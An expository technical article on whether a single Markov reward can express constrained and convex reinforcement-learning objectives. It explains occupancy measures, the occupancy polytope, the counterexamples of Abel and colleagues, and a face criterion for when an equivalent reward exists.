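# Whether a single reward can express constrained and convex objectives in reinforcement learning

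## Rewards, occupancy measures and the two kinds of objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the expected sum of these rewards. The designer specifies the goal through the reward and leaves the learning algorithm to find a way to achieve it. For example, a chess program might receive +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it and 0 otherwise.

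Not every goal comes in that form. An engineer may want the robot to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its average battery use below a limit. A researcher may want an agent to spread its time evenly over the rooms of an unfamiliar building, or to divide its time the way a human demonstrator does. Under goals like the researcher's, the value of a visit to the kitchen depends on how often the agent goes there. Can maximising one fixed reward still be equivalent to pursuing one of these goals? For a large class of goals, this question has an exact answer, which comes from the geometry of the behaviours that an environment allows.

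### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Researchers call this the reward hypothesis.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) pairs the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Sutton and three co-authors defended a related and bolder thesis, that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this.

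*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis began as a way to organise thinking, not as a theorem. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári distinguishes two readings of it. The first is research advice to work on problems with a single objective, because progress there is fastest. The second is the claim that one reward function suffices for any problem an agent might face. Only the second can be refuted mathematically. It is also the one that matters to a person training an agent, because if no reward has the intended behaviour as its optimum, even a perfect optimiser will produce something else.

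### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states and a set of actions (both finite here), a distribution μ over starting states, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward also depends only on these, and it is stationary, meaning that the same function r applies at every step.

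A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, with π(a | s) the probability of choosing action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one randomises. A policy could depend on the whole history of the interaction, but for an agent that only wants to maximise a return, some policy that depends only on the current state is always optimal, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

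The return is the sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. Some papers instead add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, or take the long-run average reward per step. The geometry below looks much the same in all three settings, and the details are given for the discounted one.

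### Occupancy measures

Policies are awkward objects to optimise over directly, because a small change in what the agent does in one state alters how often it reaches all the others. The usual remedy is to describe a policy by where the agent ends up spending its time. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and the probabilities come from following π. On the survival reading of γ, d(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s taking action a at the moment when the interaction ends. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in much the same way, as a probability distribution with time averaged out. The entries are non-negative and add up to 1. They record an average over possible runs, so no single run need look like d.

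The expected return depends on the policy only through d. The argument takes three lines. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs (s, a) of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · r(s, a). Multiply by (1 − γ)γᵗ and add over t. Then swap the two sums, which is legitimate because the discounted series converges, and the weight that collects on each r(s, a) is exactly d(s, a). So

(1 − γ) × expected return = Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) d(s, a) = ⟨r, d⟩.

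The right-hand side is the inner product of the reward vector and the occupancy vector. The constant 1 − γ scales every policy's return equally, so it does not change which policy is best.

Which lists d can an agent achieve? The transition probabilities impose a bookkeeping rule, one equation for each state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

The left side is the total weight on state s. On the right, the first term is the weight from starting in s, and the second is the weight that flows in from other pairs. Summing the equations over all states shows that the total weight is 1, so this doesn't have to be a separate condition. Together with d(s, a) ≥ 0, these linear equations define the occupancy polytope K, a convex shape with flat sides. K is exactly the set of occupancy measures that policies can produce.

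To get the policy back from d, divide:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′).

In states the agent never visits, the denominator is zero and the policy can choose any action, so several policies can share one occupancy measure. Szepesvári uses this method to show that letting policies use memory does not enlarge K. For any policy, including one that depends on the past, dividing its d by the state totals gives a memoryless policy. The state totals of both policies satisfy the same flow equations, which have only one solution, so the two occupancy measures are equal.

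A two-room environment illustrates the recipe. The agent starts in the left room, where it can stay or go, and once it enters the right room it remains there. With γ = 0.9, and occupancies listed in the order (left, stay), (left, go), (right, stay), an agent that always stays has d = (1, 0, 0), and one that goes at once has d = (0, 0.1, 0.9). An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows one of these two policies forever has the average of the two, (0.5, 0.05, 0.45). Dividing the occupancy of (left, stay) by the total for the left room gives a staying probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. A memoryless agent must therefore stay with probability 0.91 at each step in the left room, not 0.5, to match the coin-tosser's occupancies. Averaging occupancy measures is not the same as averaging action probabilities, so a problem that looks simple in terms of d can look complicated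 in terms of π.

### Why a corner is always optimal

In terms of d, ordinary reinforcement learning is the linear program of maximising ⟨r, d⟩ over K. The reward r is a direction, and the best policies correspond to the points of K furthest in that direction. At least one of these points is a corner of K.

The corners of K, meaning the points that are not mixtures of other points in K, are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a short proof. Suppose that the occupancy measure d of a deterministic policy were a mixture of two others, d₁ and d₂. In every state, d puts zero weight on all actions but one. Since d₁ and d₂ have no negative entries, they must be zero wherever d is zero. Their policies therefore take the same actions as d's policy in every state they visit, so d₁ and d₂ both equal d, and d is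 a corner.

Conversely, every corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. For any corner, some linear function, and therefore some reward, has its unique maximum there. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, which in each state takes an action with the highest expected return from that point on and breaks ties by a fixed rule. Since the maximum is unique, that policy's occupancy measure must be the corner.

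In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the same result for long-run averages, without discounting, assuming that no policy splits the environment into separate regions in which the agent could settle for good. They also show that the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in exactly one state, so a policy on the edge between them needs to randomise only in that state. For interactions of fixed length, *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes the same correspondence between extreme points and deterministic policies.

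K has finitely many corners, but often a great many. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million. If two neighbouring corners earn the same return under a reward, so does every point on the edge between them. In general, the maximisers of a linear function over K form a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a larger flat side or, when every policy earns the same return, all of K, so no reward can make a point in the middle of an edge the only maximiser.

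### One state, two actions

The smallest environment that shows all this has one state and two actions, A and B, both of which return the agent to that state. Murphy's overview treats such a problem, known as a bandit, as a special case of the general framework. The flow equation holds automatically for any γ. If the agent chooses A with probability x, its occupancy measure is the pair (x, 1 − x). K is the line segment of all such pairs with x between 0 and 1, and its endpoints correspond to always choosing A and always choosing B.

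Suppose that A gives reward r_A and B gives reward r_B. The expected reward per step is r_B + x(r_A − r_B), which is linear in x. If r_A > r_B, the only maximiser is x = 1; if r_A < r_B, it is x = 0; if the rewards are equal, every x is optimal. These three cases produce the three faces of K, which are its two endpoints and the whole segment.

### Constrained and convex objectives

A constrained MDP has several reward functions in place of one. The agent maximises its expected return under the first while its expected return under each of the others stays at or above a threshold:

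maximise ⟨r₀, d⟩ over d in K, subject to ⟨rᵢ, d⟩ ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

An upper limit on a quantity such as battery use takes the same form if that quantity is counted as a negative reward. Szepesvári's examples include software for a self-driving car, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and a government that wants to slow a virus without stopping the economy. With a common discount factor, each constraint is one more linear inequality on d, so the problem is still a linear program, but over a smaller polytope than K. The constraints can create corners that K did not have. In the one-state example, suppose the agent maximises its use of A but must choose B at least 30% of the time. The best it can do is x = 0.7, which is in the interior of the original segment, so a constraint can require the agent to randomise.

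The second kind of objective replaces the linear function with a convex one. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) formulates the agent's problem as minimising f(d) over K, where f is convex. This means that the value of f at a mixture of any two occupancy measures is no greater than the same mixture of their values. Linear functions are convex, so ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case f(d) = −⟨r, d⟩. When f is not linear, the objective may have no equivalent reward.

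**Maximum-entropy exploration.** Here f(d) = Σ d(s, a) log d(s, a), which is the negative of the entropy of d. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) credits Hazan and colleagues with introducing this objective as a principled way for an agent to explore when it has no reward to pursue. In the one-state example, f is 0 at both ends of the segment and reaches its minimum of −log 2, about −0.69, at x = ½, where the agent uses both actions equally.

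**Matching an expert.** The agent minimises the mismatch between its occupancy measure d and the expert's, d_E. The mismatch can be, for example, the squared distance ‖d − d_E‖² or the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(d ‖ d_E), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the expert in the one-state example chooses A 70% of the time, the squared distance is 2(x − 0.7)², and its only minimum is at x = 0.7.

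**Distance to a target set.** Let C be a convex set of acceptable occupancy measures and f(d) the distance from d to the nearest point of C. Because f(d) is zero for every d in C, the designer can ask for behaviour within some bounds without ranking the behaviours that meet them. If C is the set of pairs in which x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, every policy with x in that range is optimal.

The two kinds of objective overlap. A constrained MDP becomes a convex objective if f equals −⟨r₀, d⟩ where the constraints hold and infinity where they fail. Algorithms often need a smoother f. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) assumes utilities that change smoothly with the occupancy measure, and includes safety limits as penalties that grow with the violation. A problem can also combine constraints with a nonlinear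 objective, as when an agent explores as widely as possible within a safety limit.

Convexity in d makes these problems easier to solve, because any local optimum in K is also a global optimum. This advantage only partly carries over to large neural networks. As Milosevic and Scherf stress, the map from a network's parameters to the occupancy measure is far from convex, so training can settle in a local optimum whatever the shape of f.

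Zahavy and colleagues minimise a convex cost f, while Lin and colleagues maximise a concave utility F. Setting F = −f turns one problem into the other with the same optimal policies, so maximising the entropy and minimising the negative entropy are equivalent. Maximising a convex function is a different problem, because its largest value over a polytope always occurs at a corner. In the one-state example, an agent that maximised x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) because of a sign error would settle on a single action.

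## What it means for a reward to represent an objective

Whether one reward can replace a constrained or convex objective depends on what counts as a replacement. Suppose the designer of the one-state agent wants it to choose A 70% of the time. If A and B earn the same reward, choosing A 70% of the time is optimal, but so is every other policy, and an agent trained on this reward could learn any of them. A useful reward therefore has to do more than make the intended policy optimal.

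### Four senses of "represent"

In the weakest sense, a reward represents an objective if the desired policy is among the reward's optimal policies. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it represents every objective in this sense.

A stricter sense, **exact optima**, requires the reward's optimal policies to be the desired ones and no others. The 70% policy fails this test because it lies in the interior of the segment.

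An even stricter sense requires the reward to give policies the **same ranking** as the objective. A policy that does better on the objective must earn a higher return, and policies that tie on the objective must earn equal returns. A reward with the same ranking also has the right optima, but the converse is false. If the one-state example has a third action C, and the objective is to minimise the squared distance to the policy that always chooses A, then a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B and C has exactly the right optimum. But the squared distance is 2 for always choosing B or always choosing C, and 1.5 for mixing them equally, which is better. No reward can reproduce this ranking, because if always choosing B and always choosing C earn the same return, every mixture of them earns that return too.

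In the last sense, the same reward must work in **several environments** that share states and actions but differ in transition probabilities. A designer can require this in addition to exact optima or the same ranking.

All of these comparisons must hold everything but the objective fixed. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires the single-reward problem to have the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor as the original. Otherwise, the designer could add what the agent has done so far to the state, and then reward things that the original state does not record. The agent would then face a larger problem with more policies to choose from.

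### Why a single policy is too easy a test

It is easy to design a reward that singles out one deterministic policy as optimal. In each state, the designer gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. Following the policy earns 0, and departing from it in any state the agent reaches earns less, so any other optimal policy can differ from it only in states the agent never reaches. Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" in this form. The method is of little practical help, since a designer who knows the right action in every state does not need reinforcement learning.

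The same method works for some sets of policies. The designer chooses one or more allowed actions in each state and gives them a reward of 0, and gives all other actions −1. The optimal policies are then exactly those that take only allowed actions. Skalse and Abate prove that no other set of policies can be the set of optimal policies for a reward, if "optimal" means optimal from every state. Under any reward, an optimal policy can choose freely among the best actions in each state, whatever it does in other states. Setting the occupancies of all disallowed actions to zero leaves a face of the polytope K.

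This condition excludes some ordinary instructions. No reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because playing rock every time would also be optimal. A reward also cannot express "always go in the same direction" on a grid. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then going north in some states and east in others is also optimal.

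Skalse and Abate mostly work with the same-ranking sense because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, such as robotics. A reward that has the right optimum but ranks the other policies wrongly can therefore lead training to a bad policy. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the same reason in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They compare 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy rankings each can express in every environment, and argue that none is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. For instance, linear temporal logic uses a formula that each run either satisfies or violates. It cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces a single run, which scores 0 or 1.

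Requiring a reward to rank all policies as the objective does can be too demanding. A reward that puts two terrible policies in the wrong order may do no harm, since training may never come near either. Exact optima are a more useful test for proofs of impossibility, because if no reward has the same optimal policies as the objective, none has the same ranking either. A reward with the right optimal policies may still misorder the others.

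### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, who only maximises reward. Alice decides what she wants, then has to translate it into a reward. The paper covers three forms her task might take.

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice lists the deterministic policies she would accept. In the standard version, these must all tie for the highest return, and all other deterministic policies must do worse. A looser "range" version lets the acceptable policies earn different returns as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
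- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks deterministic policies, possibly leaving some pairs unranked, and the returns must agree with every comparison she makes.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of N state–action pairs, and the discounted sum of rewards along each sequence must agree with her ranking. She can express a preference such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty.

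Abel and colleagues use these forms because naming a goal or an optimal policy leaves too much out. Their example is a textbook four-by-three grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish walking straight into the fire from standing still at the start, though both fail.

The analysis assumes a finite environment with a fixed discount factor, measures returns from the start state, and ignores how a reward affects the speed of learning. As before, rewards cannot depend on earlier history, but here they may also depend on the next state. Such rewards are standard and represent the immediate worth of a situation. Rewards for whole histories are harder to learn because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

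The main theorem is negative. For each of the three forms, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

### Different actions in two states

The main counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent starts on the left and moves to the other state at every step, whichever action it takes. The policy πᵢⱼ takes action i on the left and action j on the right. Alice wants the agent to use different actions in the two states, so she accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ and rejects π₁₁ and π₂₂.

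The actions do not affect where the agent goes, so every policy has the same share of discounted time on the left, w = 1/(1 + γ). Scaled by 1 − γ, the return of π₁₂ is

V₁₂ = w · r(left, 1) + (1 − w) · r(right, 2),

and the others follow the same pattern. Adding them in pairs gives

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁,

because each side contains each of the four rewards once, with the same weight. Now suppose that π₁₂ and π₂₁ tie for the highest return, V*. The right side is then 2V*. Neither V₁₁ nor V₂₂ can exceed V*, so both must equal it. Making Alice's two policies optimal makes all four policies optimal.

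The range version also fails, because if two pairs of numbers have the same sum, both numbers in one pair cannot be larger than both in the other. A set of acceptable policies is a special case of an ordering, so the example also proves the theorem for orderings of policies. The same sums, taken over two-step trajectories, prove it for trajectories. Abel and colleagues add that Alice still cannot express the task with a reward if she chooses different transition probabilities or a different discount factor.

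In this environment, K is a rectangle with the four policies at its corners. The two acceptable policies are at opposite corners, so the only face that contains both is the whole rectangle.

If Alice also accepts π₁₁ and rejects only π₂₂, the standard version still fails, because three corners of a rectangle do not form a face. But the range version succeeds, because a reward can give every acceptable policy a higher return than π₂₂. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives total returns of 10 for π₁₁, 5.3 for π₁₂, 4.7 for π₂₁ and 0 for π₂₂.

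Thresholds can express the original task. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) treats a policy as acceptable if its returns under several rewards all reach set thresholds, as in a constrained MDP. Here, one reward can give 1 for each use of action 2, with a threshold of 2, and another can give −1, with a threshold of −8. A policy is then acceptable exactly when its discounted number of uses is between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted numbers for π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂ are 0, 4.7, 5.3 and 10, so only the two desired policies, π₁₂ and π₂₁, are acceptable.

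Miura also finds the general conditions. One reward with one threshold can separate two groups of policies if and only if no mixture of the first group's occupancy measures is also a mixture of the second's. The condition fails here because the rectangle's diagonals cross. Several rewards, each with its own threshold, are enough if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of acceptable ones. Deterministic policies with distinct occupancy measures meet this weaker condition because those measures are corners of K.

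### Finding a reward or proving there is none

Some tasks have no reward that expresses them, but an algorithm can efficiently identify the tasks that do. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues use a linear program whose unknowns are the rewards r(s, a) and a margin ε.

1. List the "fringe", which consists of all unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
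2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return. This is a linear equation in r for each of them, since the return is ⟨r, d⟩ up to a constant.
4. Require the return of every fringe policy to be lower by at least ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. If not, no reward does.

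The rewards must stay within some fixed range for a largest ε to exist, because doubling every reward doubles the margin.

In the two-state example, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. Step 4 requires V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂. Adding these and using V₁₂ = V₂₁ gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. But V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁, so ε cannot be positive.

Checking only the fringe is enough, even when Alice rejects many other policies, because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. Suppose the optimal policy were unacceptable. A path of such changes from an acceptable policy to the optimal one would have to leave the acceptable set, and the first policy outside it would be on the fringe. Every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one, so the return would have dropped. The optimal policy must therefore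 be acceptable. Now take a path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one. The last policy before the path enters the acceptable set is on the fringe. It is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every acceptable policy, so the starting policy is also worse than every acceptable one.

Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 8 neighbours that differ from it in a single state.

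Orderings are simpler, since each comparison between two policies or two trajectories becomes one linear constraint. The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's list, although a complete ranking of all deterministic policies is exponentially long. The method must also be allowed to use any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that if the rewards must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists for an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely.

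Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that a designer can treat a negative answer from these algorithms as a sign that the agent's state may leave out something the task depends on.

### How often random tasks have a reward

Abel and colleagues also measured how often a reward can express a random set of acceptable policies. For each data point, they drew 200 sets and ran the linear program on each. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. They controlled the difference between policies by starting from one random policy and making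 the others from it, flipping a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to change the action there.

In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that represented them. The share that had one fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became more different from one another. The paper describes the secondtrend as perhaps the most striking. The range version succeeded more often than the standard one. The paper cautions that the trends may depend on the environments chosen.

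Skalse and Abate's condition explains both declines. If every policy reaches every state, a set of policies that a reward can express contains every combination of the actions allowed in each state. Its size is therefore the product of the number of allowed actions in each state. With three actions per state, a set of five or seven policies cannot have this form. A set of two can, but only if the two policies differ in exactly one state. In an environment of the default size, only 8 of the 80 other policies differ from a given policy in exactly one state.

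The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples, but it does not measure how often realistic goals are inexpressible, since people do not choose goals by drawing policies at random.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the linear program produces. They used the textbook grid, with a 35% chance at each step that the agent would slip sideways, and treated two policies as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. With the computed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of the two, but with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison favoured the computed reward, which already contained detailed information about the acceptable policies.

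### One reward for several environments

A reward that expresses a task in one environment may fail in another with the same states and actions. To prove this, Abel and colleagues use a pair of environments in which the agent's first move takes it to state 1 or state 2 at random. After that, in the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this policy brings the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In the second, the same policy brings the agent to state 2 and keeps it there, so the reward needs the opposite signs, and no reward that depends only on the state works in both environments.

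The proof requires that the reward not depend on the action. A reward of 0 for Alice's preferred actions and −1 for the others works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspected that similar failures exist for action-dependent rewards but did not prove it.

A reward that expresses an ordering of policies in one environment may not express it in another. For the agent that alternates between left and right, suppose that Alice ranks π₁₁ first, π₁₂ and π₂₁ equal second, and π₂₂ last. Let Δ_L be the extra reward for choosing action 1 over action 2 on the left, and Δ_R the same on the right. The tie requires w · Δ_L = (1 − w) · Δ_R. With γ = 0.9, w is about 0.526, so Δ_L must be 0.9 times Δ_R. If the agent instead lands on the left or the right with equal probability after each step, w is 0.55, and Δ_L must be about 0.82 times Δ_R. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward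 suits both, because the two equations hold together only if both differences are zero, in which case all four policies tie.

If Alice knows in advance which environments the agent might face, and there are finitely many, she can put all their constraints into one linear program. Solving it gives a common reward if one exists.

The meaning of some instructions depends on the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it does return. In any one environment, the designer can penalise entering states from which the agent cannot return, but which states those are depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that for every task of this kind, each environment has a reward that ranks policies as the task does. No single reward does so in every environment,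 unless the task's dependence on the transitions makes no difference to how it ranks policies. They do not regard a separate reward for each environment as a solution, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that the designer does not yet know.

### Policies as definitions of goals

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals in terms of policies. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy proposed, then a goal that already specifies the agent's behaviour takes little intelligence to achieve, because the agent only has to carry out the policy or express it in another form. They instead define a goal as a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over probability distributions on histories. This definition does not refer to the environment. The environment limits which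 histories can occur, and the agent has to work out which policy leads to the preferred ones.

The objection is strongest against a second counterexample in Abel and colleagues, in which the agent never reaches one of the two states. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the state the agent occupies and action 1 in the unreachable state. A policy that takes action 2 in both states has the same occupancy measure, so the two policies earn the same return under every reward, and no reward can express the task. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another exactly when, from some time onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good. Two policies that produce identical histories must therefore be equally good, so on this account Alice's preference does not reflect a goal.

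Miura excludes such tasks with a consistency condition, which requires that no acceptable policy have the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. Constrained and convex objectives always meet this condition because they depend on a policy only through its occupancy measure d.

The objection also has less force when the policies serve only to test a reward. In the thought experiment, Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob. He sees only the rewards, not her list, and still has to find a good policy. Likewise, a designer who wants an agent to explore evenly writes down an entropy function, not a list of policies. That function and the environment determine the optimal policies, and the test is whether a proposed reward has the same ones.

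The task of taking different actions in two states remains a counterexample even when goals are redefined as preferences over histories. Alice can state the task as such a preference, and the two pairs of policies produce different histories. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to one of their axioms about preferences, which the task violates because the better action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other.

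## When a convex objective has an equivalent reward

Constrained and convex objectives depend on a policy only through its occupancy measure d, so we can compare an objective f with a reward r by comparing the set of points in the polytope K that minimise f with the set that maximise ⟨r, d⟩. We call r equivalent to f if the two sets are the same, which is the exact-optima sense of "represent".

An equivalent reward would be useful because many standard algorithms need one. Q-learning, for example, relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that the equation fails for a general concave utility of d, because the utility is not a sum of contributions from separate steps.

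### An objective with no equivalent reward

Lemma 1 of Zahavy and colleagues states that for some environment and some convex objective f, no stationary reward has the same optimal set as f.

1. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the maximisers of ⟨r, d⟩ always include a corner of K.
2. For some f, no deterministic policy is optimal. Negative entropy in the one-state example, for instance, is lowest only when the agent chooses each action half the time.

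The reward's optimal set contains a corner and the objective's does not, so the two sets differ whatever the reward is.

The same paper's abstract states more broadly that convex goals "cannot be formulated using stationary reward functions". That is true of some convex goals but not all, since ordinary reward maximisation is also a convex goal.

The proof also limits when a designer can find a reward whose optimal policies all minimise f, even if it leaves out some of f's minimisers. A perfect optimiser of such a reward would still behave as intended. Such a reward exists exactly when f has a deterministic minimiser. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so if all its optimal policies minimise f, then f has a deterministic minimiser. Conversely, the occupancy measure of a deterministic minimiser is a corner of K, and some reward has its only maximum there.

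### The reward at the optimum

In the weakest sense of "represent", a differentiable convex objective always has a reward. Let d* minimise f over K, and let d be any other point of K. Since K is convex, it contains the whole segment from d* to d. Moving along this segment from d* cannot lower f, so the slope of f at the start is not negative:

⟨∇f(d*), d − d*⟩ ≥ 0 for every d in K.

The gradient ∇f(d*) gives the rate at which f increases with the weight on each state-action pair. Since d* minimizes f, ⟨∇f(d*), d − d*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible d. With the reward r* = −∇f(d*), this inequality becomes ⟨r*, d*⟩ ≥ ⟨r*, d⟩, so d* is optimal for r*.

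All other minimisers of f are optimal for r* too. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so if d′ is another minimiser, then

f(d′) ≥ f(d*) + ⟨∇f(d*), d′ − d*⟩.

The two values of f are equal, so the inner product cannot be positive. By the earlier inequality it cannot be negative either. It is therefore zero, and d′ earns the same return as d*. (If f has kinks, a subgradient, which is the slope of a plane that touches f from below, can replace the gradient. For hard constraints, Lagrange multipliers play a similar part.)

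The two-room environment shows how little this result helps the designer. The agent starts in the left room, where it can stay or go to the right room, which it can never leave. With γ = 0.9, every occupancy measure over staying in the left room, going, and being in the right room has the form (1 − t, 0.1t, 0.9t), where t = 0 means always staying and t = 1 means going at once. Entropy is highest at t ≈ 0.58, where d* is about (0.42, 0.06, 0.52). For negative entropy, r*(s, a) = −log d*(s, a) − 1. Dropping the −1, which affects all policies equally, leaves rewards of about 0.87 for staying in the left room, 2.85 for going and 0.65 for being in the right room.

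To compute these three numbers, the designer must already know d*, the solution to the problem. Using an estimate of d instead is difficult in a large environment because, as Zhang and colleagues note, estimates of distributions over large spaces converge very slowly.

The reward values also depend on the environment. If the door starts to stick, so that an attempt to go works only half the time, an agent that always tries to go has occupancies of about (0, 0.18, 0.82). Under the old reward it earns 1.05 per step (after scaling the return by 1 − γ), against 0.87 for always staying, and always trying to go is the only optimal policy. Its occupancy entropy is 0.47, while the best policy in the changed environment achieves 0.96.

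Even in the original environment, r* does not distinguish the policy that explores best from the others. Always staying earns 0.87, and going at once earns 0.1 × 2.85 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.87. Every other policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of the occupancy measures of these two, so every policy earns 0.87.

The gradient is more useful if the reward can change during training. Milosevic and Scherf compute the gradient at the agent's current policy and use it as a temporary reward. Similarly, Lin and colleagues estimate a reward that depends on the current occupancies.

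### The face criterion

Some convex objectives do have an equivalent reward, and the geometry of K determines which. A face of K is a convex subset F with the following property: if a point of F is a mixture of two points of K, with positive weight on both, then both of those points are in F. Let M be the set of minimisers of f over K. Then

**f has an equivalent reward if and only if M is a face of K.**

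If a reward r is equivalent to f, then M is a face. This direction follows from the linearity of returns. Suppose some point of M is a mixture of d₁ and d₂. Its return is the maximum, and it is also the weighted average of the returns of d₁ and d₂. Neither of those returns can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it, and d₁ and d₂ are also in M. Since M is convex, being the set of minimisers of a convex function, it is a face.

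For the other direction, suppose M is a face. By a standard result, every face of a polytope comes from turning some of its defining inequalities into equalities. The inequalities that define K are d(s, a) ≥ 0, so M is the set of points in K where certain entries are zero. If those state-action pairs have a reward of −1 and all others have a reward of 0, the return is zero on M and negative everywhere else in K.

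This second half relies on K having flat sides. A running track's outline, two straight edges joined by two semicircles, encloses a convex region. Each point where a straight edge meets a semicircle is a face of that region, but no linear function has its only maximum there, because the one line that touches the region at that point also contains the whole straight edge. This problem does not arise in finite environments.

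The proof also gives a test for whether an equivalent reward exists. The test assigns −1 to every state-action pair that no minimiser of f uses, and 0 to the rest. If this reward is not equivalent to f, no reward is. As with r*, the designer must solve the problem before constructing this reward, so the test does not help to find the intended behaviour.

The criterion is simplest when f is strictly convex, meaning that its value at any mixture of two different points is less than the same mixture of their values. Such an f has only one minimiser in K. A single point is a face of K only if it is a corner, so an equivalent reward exists exactly when the optimal occupancy measure comes from a deterministic policy.

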